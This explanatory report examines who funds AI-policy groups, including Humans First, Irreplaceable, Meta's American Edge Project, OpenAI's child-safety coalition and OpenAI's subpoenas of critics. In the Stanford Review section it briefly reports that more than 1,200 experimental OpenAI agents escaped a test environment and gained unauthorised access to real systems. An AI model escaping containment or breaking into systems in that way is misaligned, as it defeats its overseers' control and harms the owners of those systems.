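Schachtel was right about who founded Humans First, and CAIS did provide its first known money, which was a loan. Several months after the relaunch, Kremer told Transformer that the group had not yet repaid the loan, but she would not say how large it was. Humans First did not answer when Transformer asked whether it had other funders. A group that campaigns against "big AI money" could reasonably have told supporters on its website who had set it up and lent it money.

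The link to Moskovitz is less direct. Coefficient Giving funded CAIS, which lent money to Humans First, but none of the exposés found a grant from Coefficient Giving to Humans First. Transformer reported that Coefficient had given CAIS more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024, roughly two years before Zhang and Agarwal incorporated the new group. Kremer said that Moskovitz had not given money to CAIS for several years and that Humans First had taken none from him. Even if she is right about the dates, CAIS could have relied partly on his earlier support to make the loan.

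Whether Humans First was astroturf, a campaign that only looks like a citizens' movement, depends on whether one considers its organisers or the people at its events. Professionals at an established nonprofit planned the organisation and recruited its leaders, but the people at its events seem to have come for their own reasons. When Transformer's reporter went to a protest that Humans First co-hosted against a data centre in New Jersey, local residents knew little about the group beyond its name. The protesters in one of the group's photographs were apparently real, although a political consultant had claimed they were AI-generated.

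Schachtel offered little support for his claim about censorship. He argued that EA-aligned groups had a politically one-sided idea of "harmful" AI content and would end up enforcing the standards they proposed, but he did not quote any Humans First proposal to restrict what AI systems could say. The group's campaigns have been about political donations, state AI laws and data centres. In May 2026 it published a letter from more than 60 Trump supporters asking the president to have the most powerful new models examined and approved before release. It is fair to object that a future government could misuse that power to control what models say, but this does not show that censorship was the aim.

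The evidence that effective altruists duped the conservatives is mixed. CAIS did look for people who could appeal to the right, as Schachtel said. But Allen had summed up his views on AI as "Humans First" by May 2025, before the talks that he says led to the organisation. He knew he was working with people from CAIS, and he told Transformer that he had never accepted their view that AI would bring collective ruin. Kremer's case supports Schachtel more. She said she had learned what effective altruism was only a couple of months before she spoke to Transformer, so she had probably joined without knowing much about the network that had set up the group. But her stated reasons for joining, such as chatbots manipulating children, are common among conservatives who have never dealt with CAIS.

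In April, The Dossier treated the relaunch as a vindication. Schachtel argued that a real movement could not change from bipartisan to conservative so quickly, and that the lack of an internal backlash was "the final piece of evidence". Allen's departure suggests there was some backlash. In March, Schachtel had called the group's bipartisanship a disguise, and he now said the same of its conservatism, so it is hard to see what the group could have done to convince him it was sincere.

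Schachtel also overstated what other journalists had confirmed. In a follow-up, The Dossier claimed that NBC News had acknowledged the core of its reporting, including the $12 million and the plan to make AI safety more palatable to conservatives. But NBC News had reported the plan only as his allegation, alongside the denials, and had not mentioned the $12 million.

### The $43 billion machine

In late April 2026, the Bull Moose Project, an "America First" advocacy group, tried to total the whole network's money in *The $43 Billion Machine*. It counted $5.9 billion that EA donors and people connected with Anthropic had already spent and $37.8 billion that they had pledged. People dispute the headline totals in this and other exposés, largely because they disagree about which money to count.

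The donors have promised but not yet given more than 85% of the $43 billion. The report predicted that much of it would come from Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. It also predicted that the money would go to nonprofits opposed to Trump's AI policies, but a pledge to give money away does not determine who will receive it.

The money already spent also covers much more than AI. In the press release *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, Buzzetti said that the groups had spent $6 billion to support "Democrats and left-wing causes". The report attributed $3.9 billion in grants to Coefficient Giving alone. Coefficient is a major funder of global health and animal welfare, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The Next Web reported that about half of the $2 billion Coefficient expects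 to give in 2026 will go to global health charities recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell, although Coefficient called that increase a one-off. Buzzetti's description would count global health grants as support for left-wing causes.

The report has stronger evidence about election donations. It counted more than $611 million in political giving, including $135 million from Moskovitz, and 99.8% of the total went to Democrats. That split is consistent with a 2024 survey, cited in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026), in which 70% of effective altruists placed themselves on the left.

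But donations to Democrats don't necessarily support AI safety. The report included Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, among the network's main funders, which makes the network look larger. SB 1047 was the best-known bill that AI safety groups had supported, and according to Astral Codex Ten, Hoffman was one of its prominent opponents in Silicon Valley.

The Bull Moose Project also found that the movement had hired about six lobbyists and firms with Republican connections. The Washington Examiner quoted the group's view that they were there to provide the movement with "cover". That may be true, but almost any organisation that wants a bill to pass hires lobbyists who know members of both parties. By the report's reasoning, the movement would look partisan whether or not it hired Republicans.

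### Irreplaceable

Ornstein, the strategist who had confirmed the loan to Humans First, appeared in another exposé that September. By then he was working for Irreplaceable, a campaign that launched on August 28, 2026, with several veterans of climate groups. Its demand was "Freeze AI Now", and it called a national student walkout for October 20.

Protos, a news site that covers cryptocurrency, reported in *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* that the Irreplaceable campaign was offering organisers $2,000 a week. Each would cover about a dozen universities and run a programme for social media creators. Protos found that the campaign's privacy page named an Education Fund and an Action Fund, but that its public pages named no donors.

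Protos based the link to effective altruism on two pieces of evidence. The Atlantic had identified Ornstein as a strategist for Irreplaceable who also worked at CAIS. The founder of an AI safety fellowship had introduced him to the EA community as one of 14 new "AI Safety Communicators", and had described Irreplaceable as originating from CAIS. Protos did not find incorporation papers, a loan or a grant, so the financial evidence is weaker than for Humans First. Irreplaceable launched while Humans First was still turning its progressive wing into a separate organisation. It may be that organisation, but Protos did not establish this.

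The salaries alone do not make the campaign astroturf, since trade unions and political parties also pay organisers. Protos did not report that anyone had paid students to walk out. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 22 partners, including National Nurses United, Public Citizen and the Women's March, which have their own members and were not set up by CAIS. But the campaign has enough money to pay people $2,000 a week, and students deciding whether to join could not find the source of that money on its website.

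### The Stanford Review and the call for a slowdown

The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, made the broadest claim of co-ordination. It investigated events from July to September 2026 and alleged that effective altruists had planned a campaign to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown in AI development, and had exploited a security incident to do it.

On July 21, OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that more than 1,200 of OpenAI's experimental AI agents had escaped a test environment and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Two days later, two congressmen introduced AI bills. On July 28, about 1,300 employees of American AI labs published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. In August, two research groups published a 91-page report on the escape. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly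 resigned from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for AI labs and the government to co-ordinate to limit the pace of development.

The Review looked into the people and groups involved at each stage:

| Group | Part in the events | Links to effective altruism that the Review reported |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelight AI Standards | Supported the employees' letter | Page Hedley, one of its leaders, has had an account on the EA Forum, a discussion site, since 2015. He worked at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. |
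| Encode AI | Supported the employees' letter | Its publicly disclosed funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. |
| METR | Co-wrote the report on the incident | Its founder, Beth Barnes, has had a forum account since 2014 and started an EA society at Exeter. |
| Redwood Research | Co-wrote the report on the incident | Its founder, Buck Shlegeris, has had a forum account since 2014. Its largest donors include Coefficient Giving. |

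Many of these people belong to the same social and professional circle, and some of their employers have the same donors. This is useful to know, particularly about METR and Redwood, because the Review described their report as an independent investigation. But some of the links mean very little, such as having an account on a public forum, which anyone can open. Hedley worked at Longview in 2024 and 2025, after FTX had collapsed, so the grant from Bankman-Fried's fund is not evidence of who was influencing him. The Review also reported that Shlegeris had once dated Caroline Ellison, a former colleague of Bankman-Fried who went to prison for her part in the fraud. That relationship has no bearing on whether the report about OpenAI's agents was accurate.

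The timing of Coxon's resignation is better evidence of planning. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he announced his departure on X. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three other accounts shared the announcement within 15 minutes. One belonged to Nathan Calvin, formerly of CAIS and now Encode AI's general counsel, and another to Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote a well-known set of forecasts about dangerous AI. Coxon or someone close to him had probably told them in advance, though they might have seen the interview and looked for his account.

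People who leave a company in protest often prepare the publicity with journalists and allies. The Review needed to show that the same people had planned the earlier events, but it produced no message, payment or witness connecting them to those events. OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed the incident themselves. One of the two bills was an amended version of an existing proposal, so its sponsor had been working on the subject before the disclosure. Amodei's call won support within hours from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who run competing AI companies. All of them had just seen OpenAI's agents break into another company's systems, which could explain the sudden agreement that the Review found suspicious.

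## Which industry coalitions and trade groups were traced to technology money?

Humans First campaigned against big AI money without saying on its website who had set it up. Some industry-side groups have been just as vague about their backers, while others name theirs in press releases.

If a trade association publishes its members' names, a legislator can see whose interests it serves, though usually not how much each company pays. A coalition may instead take its name from a popular cause and list supporters who don't fund it. Such a list can mislead people more than no list, because the supporters look independent of the funder.

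### The trade groups that opposed SB 1047

At least eight organisations signed a 2024 letter asking Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* named the signatories, including Chamber of Progress itself, NetChoice, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the R Street Institute, a think tank. Chamber of Progress calls itself a "center-left tech industry policy coalition", and NetChoice is a trade association of internet companies, so their ties to the industry were public.

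*Working the Refs*, an investigation by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, reported that NetChoice received money directly from Facebook, now Meta, but gave no amount. The Tech Oversight Project's *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech's Super PAC Surge* claimed more broadly that Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Apple fund trade groups that go to court and advertise for them. The Tech Oversight Project is a critic of these companies, but few trade associations would deny doing this kind of work for their members.

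Meta, OpenAI and Google, three of the companies that could most easily have afforded to comply with SB 1047, also opposed it under their own names. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that this undercut a popular argument among the bill's opponents, who had called it a plot by the big AI companies to capture their regulators. Elon Musk's xAI did support the bill, and Anthropic came to support it after legislators adopted its suggestions.

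Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53, a later California bill on AI safety. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed them as opponents and named three advocacy groups, including Encode Justice, as the bill's sponsors. Legislators rely on such analyses to see who supports and opposes a bill, but the analyses don't name the organisations' donors.

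### Andreessen Horowitz and "Little Tech"

In April 2025, Andreessen Horowitz, which had itself campaigned against SB 1047 the year before, joined Y Combinator and several AI companies in launching the American Innovators Network, which campaigns for what it calls "Little Tech". Axios' *Little tech launches new policy coalition* (2025) reported the network's backers and its plan to register to lobby. The network named the same backers in its launch statement: Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Anyscale, Exowatt and Sourcegraph.

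The network itself publicised this funding, though its list of partners does not show how much each one pays. The name "Little Tech" is easier to criticise, because Andreessen Horowitz is one of the largest venture capital firms in the world. A law that slowed its biggest investments could hurt the firm without affecting most small companies.

The network's main target in 2025 was New York's RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In June it sent legislators a memo opposing the act and other AI bills, according to City & State New York's *'Little tech' lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025). The network wrote that it supported "thoughtful regulation of genuinely high-risk AI applications" but that these bills went much further. On its petition page, *Stop the RAISE Act*, the network argued that big companies might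 manage the penalties while early-stage start-ups could have to shut down. The RAISE Act covered only large developers of the most advanced models, though the worry is reasonable for some other AI laws. The page carried the notice "Paid for by American Innovators Network", so visitors would have had to look up the network's partners to learn whose money that was.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version of the RAISE Act in December 2025. In the *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, Vanessa Day, director of the American Innovators Network, thanked Hochul for changes that recognised the needs of small companies but complained about a growing "patchwork" of state rules. The network had also supported a temporary pause on state AI regulation. The American Innovators Network (2026) reported that it had more than doubled in size by April 2026 and again listed its main partners.

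IBM and Meta were similarly open about the AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open-source AI. When it launched, the coalition named more than 50 founding members and collaborators, including Cornell, Dartmouth and the University of Notre Dame. It later campaigned against the RAISE Act, warning on its campaign page that the law would drive researchers and businesses out of New York. Field (2025), in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, used Meta's public ad database to estimate that the campaign had spent $17,000 to $25,000 in a month and might have reached more than two million people.

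Field's article drew attention to the universities, whose names probably made the campaign look less like corporate lobbying. The alliance published its member list, so a reporter could ask about the members. But a university's membership does not show that it paid for the ads or agreed with them.

Openly funded groups can still make support for a policy look broader than it is. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* has 25 entries, including both Andreessen Horowitz and the American Innovators Network, and both Meta and NetChoice. Treating each entry as a separate supporter would count some of the same money twice.

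### Facebook and the American Edge Project

Facebook formed the American Edge Project, a 501(c)(4), in December 2019 to fight regulation of the technology industry. The Washington Post's *Facebook is quietly helping to set up a new pro-tech advocacy group* revealed the company's role the following May, citing documents and three anonymous sources. Facebook then acknowledged a leading role, according to TechNewsWorld's *Facebook Sets Up Political Advocacy Group as High-Tech Teeters on Edge*, but described American Edge as one of many efforts it supported.

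The Tech Transparency Project used American Edge's first tax return to trace its early funding. The return, which covered the period up to October 31, 2020, reported a single donation of $4 million from an unnamed donor. Facebook had told The Washington Post in May 2020 that it was "contributing to" the group, so the $4 million almost certainly came from Facebook.

This method stopped working as American Edge grew. Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* used tax records and CNBC's reporting to put Meta's gifts to the group over its first two financial years at $38 million. The group received another $47.5 million in 2021–22 from a source that Transformer could not identify. It took in another $31.9 million in the year to October 2023, according to Cause IQ, which compiles tax filings. The total is about $117 million in under four years, and outsiders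 can attribute only a third of it to Meta.

Doug Kelly, the group's chief executive, denied that it was hiding anything. BizPac Review's *Facebook funds shadowy lobbying group behind op-eds, ads* (2022) quotes his statement to The Washington Post that American Edge had "displayed Facebook's name prominently" on its website since launch. He also said that Meta had provided a "seed grant" and that the group had since found other funders. However, $38 million is large for a seed grant, and although there may well be other funders, the tax returns cannot confirm it.

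Kelly's reply about the website also doesn't account for people who saw the group's arguments elsewhere. American Edge had 24 member organisations, including business associations and think tanks. The Tech Transparency Project found that American Edge had paid eight of them between $7,500 and $25,000 each in 2020, and that at least four others received money directly from Facebook. So at least half of the members had financial ties to the company they were defending.

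Several of the paid members promoted American Edge's position in articles and reports:

- The Lexington Institute, a conservative think tank, received $25,000 and published a 21-page report arguing that national security depends on a strong technology sector. On the last page it disclosed that American Edge had paid for the report.
- The Small Business Entrepreneurship Council received $15,000. Its president wrote a newspaper article arguing that a Senate antitrust bill would harm small businesses.
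- The National Black Chamber of Commerce received $10,000, and its president wrote two articles about how Black-owned businesses relied on technology platforms. Facebook had listed the chamber among the groups it funded from 2015 to 2019, but dropped it from the list in 2020, the year American Edge began paying it.

The grants were small, and a conservative think tank is likely to oppose regulation without a $25,000 grant. The Tech Transparency Project did not show that any member changed its position because of the money, but it did show that a legislator who heard from several of these groups might have mistaken one company's campaign for a broad alliance. American Edge spent far more on its own advertising, at least $5.4 million by December 2021 on the Tech Transparency Project's estimate, including $935,000 to sponsor political newsletters that congressional staff read.

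In 2024 American Edge began applying the same arguments to AI. Transformer found that the group had spent between $150,000 and $190,000 on more than 150 Facebook ads from February to June, and that between 6 and 7.5 million people had seen them. The ads claimed that AI regulation would hurt small businesses and help China, and one called it "pro-China legislation". They urged people to write to their representatives without specifying any bills. When Transformer asked for comment, Kelly said that China was spending $1.4 trillion to overtake the United States in technology and that the public needed to know about the threat. Meta did not respond.

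### The Digital First Project

The Digital First Project called itself a nonprofit, but Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* reported in January 2026 that the group did not legally exist. Unlike American Edge, it was not registered and filed no tax returns. As its executive director, Nathan Leamer wrote many articles on technology policy, endorsed Cabinet nominees and commented on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Congressional committees and the White House quoted him.

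Leamer told Transformer that it was "a project within American Resolve", a 501(c)(4). Stephen DeMaura had set up American Resolve in 2022, when he was a vice president at Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. Leamer was a vice president there at the same time. The tax returns that Transformer examined show how much American Resolve received and what it paid to the firm:

| Year | Donations received | Total spending | Paid to Targeted Victory | Share of spending |
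|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $505,000 | $266,405 | $200,405 | 75% |
| 2023 | $547,000 | $399,473 | $344,038 | 86% |
| 2024 | Not given by Transformer | $157,500 | Not broken down in the filing | Unknown |

Over the first two years, about 82% of American Resolve's spending went to Targeted Victory. American Resolve described the payments as "media consulting placement" in 2022 and "media and field services" in 2023. It reported no payroll in 2022.

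People from the consultancy Targeted Victory had created American Resolve, one of its clients, and were still running it when Transformer published its report. Tad Rupp, who led American Resolve, was a partner at the firm, and the group's secretary, Jill Barclay, was a former managing director there. This overlap was unusual, but many legitimate projects operate inside a larger nonprofit without registering separately, and political groups often hire consultants to buy their ads. Donors may have been happy with the work, but nobody independent of the firm seems to have been in a position to decide whether it was worth the money.

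American Resolve also gave $20,000 in 2022 to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group that later appeared on Cruz's list of supporters. Leamer had been on the alliance's board since 2020, and DeMaura had been one of its officers since 2014. Leamer referred Transformer's questions about the grant to the two organisations. The alliance said it did not comment on grants, and DeMaura, Rupp and Targeted Victory did not reply.

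The evidence that technology companies paid for any of this is circumstantial. The Washington Post reported in 2022 that Meta had hired Targeted Victory to turn the public against TikTok, one of Meta's main competitors. In early 2023, Digital First ran ads warning about TikTok. Meta may have paid for them, but politicians in both parties were also attacking TikTok at the time, and Transformer found no payment from Meta to American Resolve. The group received just over $1 million in two years from donors whose names remain secret.

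Leamer confirmed that Digital First belonged to American Resolve, and his statement did not dispute the figures. He attacked Transformer's funding, saying that its staff had worked for or taken money from organisations "committed to an ideological crusade to stop American leadership in AI", including Open Philanthropy. Transformer publishes a list of its donors. It asked Leamer for the donors to Digital First, American Resolve and Build American AI, the industry group he had since begun to run, but he did not provide them.

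His complaint might be a reason to check Transformer's work, which is easy because the figures come from public tax returns. The returns had been available for some time, but hardly anyone had looked at them.

### OpenAI and the child-safety coalition

OpenAI's role in a California campaign was on the public record from the start, but some groups that joined the campaign did not know about it.

The campaign grew out of a dispute over a bill to protect children from chatbots. Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group, had co-sponsored it, and OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Common Sense then proposed a similar ballot measure, and OpenAI responded in December with a rival measure that largely repeated existing law. Critics called OpenAI's measure a manipulative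 attempt to block stronger protections, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI, childrens' advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026).

On January 9, 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, and Common Sense Media (2026) named OpenAI in the headline of its announcement. The new measure required companies to estimate users' ages and submit to independent safety audits, and it banned advertising aimed at children. Common Sense dropped two of its original demands: a ban on smartphones in schools and a ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit conversation.

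A political committee called the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition was to promote the measure. In OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form the company filed with California that month, the committee's official name includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president for global policy, signed the form.

At the start of April, the San Francisco Standard reported that OpenAI was the coalition's sole funder and that several child-safety groups had not known this. *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit* (Zukas, 2026) summarises the newspaper's findings. Emails in February described the ballot measure as "sponsored by Common Sense" and mentioned OpenAI only in the small print of an attached flyer. By March, when the coalition asked groups to endorse general principles on child safety, that mention was gone. Neither the coalition's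 homepage nor its membership page mentioned OpenAI.

Two of the 14 member organisations resigned when they learned of OpenAI's involvement. A third said it first heard of the connection when the Standard called. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* quotes one nonprofit leader from the Standard's report, who described "a very grimy feeling" and called the emails "pretty misleading". Josh Golin, who runs the child advocacy group Fairplay, had noticed OpenAI's involvement and declined to join. Futurism's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* quotes him as saying he did not want OpenAI to "write their own rules for how they interact with children".

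OpenAI did not reply to Gizmodo. Futurism's headline used the word "secretly", which goes too far, because OpenAI had announced its support for the measure in January and put its name in the state filing. But a small charity deciding whether to endorse child safety principles is unlikely to search California's campaign finance records first. Even people who knew that OpenAI was involved could misunderstand its role. According to the summary in Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*, a local television report described the company as "joining forces" with the coalition, as if the coalition were a separate organisation. Tom Lyon, a University of Michigan professor who studies corporate political influence, reviewed the website for the Standard and said it met the "classic definition of astroturfing".

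Gizmodo cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had pledged $10 million to promote the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, but it was unclear how much of that had reached the coalition.

Several writers also suspected Sam Altman of a personal motive. He chairs World, which sells identity and age verification and could gain customers from laws that require age checks. This is possible, but the ballot measure called for companies to estimate a user's age range, which OpenAI already does with its own software. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI wanted rules it could accept. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined other organisations in asking the company to withdraw the measure, which they said protected children too narrowly and limited families' ability to sue. At least seven families had already sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations.

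OpenAI dropped the ballot campaign and turned to the state legislature. In its emails, the coalition had claimed to be working with the offices of specific Assembly members, but those members told the Standard they had not discussed any bill with the coalition. On August 31, 2026, OpenAI openly endorsed SB 1119, a bill on children's use of chatbots. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, O'Leary (2026) wrote that the bill built on the company's earlier work, including the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Both proposals covered users' ages, independent audits and targeted advertising, though Common Sense had pressed for many of the same protections before OpenAI joined it. Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Lawmakers named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine,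 a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are among those suing OpenAI.

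## Why did OpenAI subpoena its critics about their funding?

Ann O'Leary, who signed the form that named OpenAI as the child-safety coalition's sponsor, had earlier acted as the company's attorney and spent part of 2025 trying to find out who was paying its critics. OpenAI suspected that Elon Musk was secretly backing some of the nonprofits that opposed its plan to restructure its business. Because Musk was already suing OpenAI, its lawyers could subpoena the nonprofits' records, which journalists and campaigners cannot do.

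### How a lawsuit reaches outsiders

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can make the other hand over evidence before trial, a process called discovery. Either side can also send a subpoena to people and organisations outside the dispute, ordering them to produce documents or testify. In federal cases, a party's lawyer can issue a subpoena without asking a judge first. The lawyer may only seek material relevant to a claim or defence, and must take reasonable steps to avoid putting an undue burden on the recipient.

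A recipient who thinks the demands go too far can object in writing, and the other side then has to ask a court to enforce them. The recipient can also ask a court to cancel, or "quash", the subpoena. Either response usually requires a lawyer. A nonprofit that ignores a subpoena risks being held in contempt of court, so it can't decline to answer as it could with a reporter.

Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. He left its board in 2018 and later started a competitor, xAI. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in federal court, accusing them of abandoning its charitable mission. OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims the following April, accusing Musk of a "relentless" campaign against the company, including press attacks, harassing legal claims and a "sham" takeover bid.

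Once those counterclaims were part of the case, OpenAI could argue that any money Musk gave its critics was relevant. But OpenAI's summary of the campaign listed things Musk himself had done and did not mention payments to nonprofits.

OpenAI also had a reason to ask about Meta. Musk had approached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about helping to finance the $97.4 billion bid, according to a court filing that Fortune (2025) reported in August. Zuckerberg did not join the bid.

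### The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity

OpenAI began with the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), which supported AB 501, a California bill that might have blocked the restructuring. Politico's *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links to proposal* (2025) described a letter in which OpenAI's lawyer suggested the coalition was echoing Musk's court arguments. Legislators had amended the bill by then. According to Techreport, OpenAI asked for a meeting with CANI's president, Jeffrey Mark Gardner, and for the names of the coalition's funders.

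CANI denied taking money from Musk. A spokesperson called it a "grassroots" organisation with various funders, including relatives of Suchir Balaji, an OpenAI engineer and whistleblower who had died the previous year.

The similarity between CANI's arguments and Musk's is weak evidence of a link, because anyone who thought that OpenAI's charitable assets belonged to the public would have objected to the restructuring on much the same grounds. But CANI had named only some of its donors. It was too new to have filed a tax return, and a return would probably not have named them anyway. Outsiders had only CANI's word that Musk was not a donor, so OpenAI had a better reason to question this group than most of the others.

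After trying to subpoena CANI, OpenAI filed a complaint with the California Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the state's lobbying law. Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025) quotes O'Leary's allegation of "multiple violations" of that law. According to ChainCatcher, OpenAI alleged that CANI might have made up the identity of its leaders and had failed to report what it spent lobbying for the bill. Proving these allegations would not have shown that the money came from Musk, since a group can break lobbying rules no matter who funds it.

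### The subpoenas of August 2025

*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served two subpoenas in early August on Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode. One was for Encode and the other for Calvin personally. Encode, a three-person nonprofit, had worked on SB 53, a California AI safety bill that was still before the legislature. A sheriff's deputy delivered the papers while Calvin was having dinner. Calvin told Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, that he was so surprised he gave the deputy a fist bump.

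On August 19, a process server tried to deliver two subpoenas from OpenAI to Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. Johnston was travelling, so he received the subpoenas, each 15 pages long, by email. His group had helped publish *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on how the company had changed, and had organised an open letter about its restructuring that more than 10,000 people signed.

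By mid-October, at least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas from OpenAI after criticising it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Besides CANI, Encode and The Midas Project, they included the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō, the Future of Life Institute, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

Many of the subpoenas demanded the name of everyone who had ever funded the group, along with all its documents and communications about OpenAI's restructuring. The recipients also described more specific demands:

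- The Midas Project had to say when each donor had given and how much. Johnston said the demand for communications amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation, former employee and member of the public that the group had spoken to about the restructuring.
- Encode had to provide everything it had on SB 53 or the bill's "potential impact on OpenAI". OpenAI also asked Calvin for documents about Musk and Meta, which did not exist, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Sues Nonprofits*.
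- The San Francisco Foundation received a few questions about its relationship with Musk, Zuckerberg and Meta, then a request for everything it had on OpenAI's structure and governance.
- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology reportedly had to hand over its communications about AB 501 and about SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed the year before.

### OpenAI's reasons for asking

Calvin did not describe the subpoenas in full until October. The blogger thezvi quotes him in *OpenAI #15* as saying he waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 to avoid distracting from the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered Calvin on X the same day.

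Kwon pointed out that Encode had supported Musk in the lawsuit. It had filed an amicus brief, a written argument from a non-party, opposing the restructuring. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) quotes him as saying that this, together with funding that Encode had not "fully disclosed", raised "legitimate questions about what is going on". He wanted to know whether Encode was working with third parties who had an interest in the outcome. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reported that he also called sending a sheriff's deputy standard procedure and said that OpenAI was not suing Encode or Calvin. He was right that OpenAI was not suing them, and Gizmodo's headline, which said that OpenAI "sues" nonprofits, was wrong.

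Encode had chosen to take part in the case, so it was reasonable to ask whether Musk had paid for its brief. Federal appeals courts require outsiders who file such briefs to disclose whether a party helped fund them, which takes a sentence or two. That rule does not apply in trial courts.

Kwon had less reason to suspect the other groups. He later posted that they too had seemed to oppose the restructuring and could in theory have had Musk's backing. The same was true of many organisations, including the more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups in EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that campaigned over the restructuring.

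Kwon also said that The Midas Project had "suddenly" formed around the time Musk sued. Johnston replied that it was 19 months old, Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*. That puts its start at around March 2024, five months before the federal lawsuit but very soon after Musk first sued OpenAI, in a California state court. So Kwon's timing was roughly right if he meant the earlier suit. But OpenAI was constantly in the news then, after its board had fired and rehired Altman, and people had plenty of other reasons to start a group that watched AI companies.

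O'Leary argued more generally that critics were evading the question. In The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, she said they continue to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave." That description would be unfair to some groups, but her complaint had some merit against CANI and a little against Encode, which had disclosed some of its funders but, according to Kwon, not all of them.

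### Groups that had already said no

The San Francisco Foundation, a large community charity, met with OpenAI's representatives months before receiving its subpoena. Judith Bell, its chief impact officer, told Field that the foundation said at that meeting that it had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise. OpenAI did not have to believe this, and lawyers often use subpoenas to test denials, but a request for any records of payments from Musk or Meta would have been enough to test this one.

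Johnston said he would gladly have answered the narrow question of whether Musk funded his group, with "a simple 'man I wish'". He had publicly criticised Musk's management of xAI, and his group had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year, so it was unlikely to be a front for Musk, the richest man in the world.

The Future of Life Institute is a more complicated case because Musk had funded it. He gave it $10 million for AI safety research in 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI, and the institute announced the gift at the time. The institute is also one of Encode's disclosed funders, so Musk could be linked to Encode, but only very weakly. His gift came nearly a decade before the lawsuit, and the institute later received cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin worth more than 60 times as much.

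### The breadth of the demands

OpenAI's request about SB 53 is the critics' best evidence that the company wanted more than the names of donors. A document showing that Musk had paid Encode to support the bill might have been relevant to OpenAI's counterclaims, but OpenAI asked for everything about the bill, whether or not it involved Musk. Calvin wondered what the company could gain from learning how Encode had lobbied and whom it had spoken to. Kwon said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to make it consistent with other standards. Field wrote that the company had publicly fought the bill. By either account, OpenAI was trying to influence the bill and would have benefited from seeing a rival lobbyist's messages.

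The requests also threatened to expose people who had nothing to do with funding. *The OpenAI Files* drew on confidential conversations with former employees and others close to the company, and The Midas Project held private information about people who had signed its letter. If Johnston had complied in full, OpenAI would have learned which former employees had talked about the company.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see how whether Musk had funded the nonprofits was relevant to the lawsuit, given how speculative the links were. He thought this approach might be appropriate between two huge companies but was "really oppressive" when one side was a small nonprofit. Searching the records or going to court to avoid it would be expensive. He said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees.

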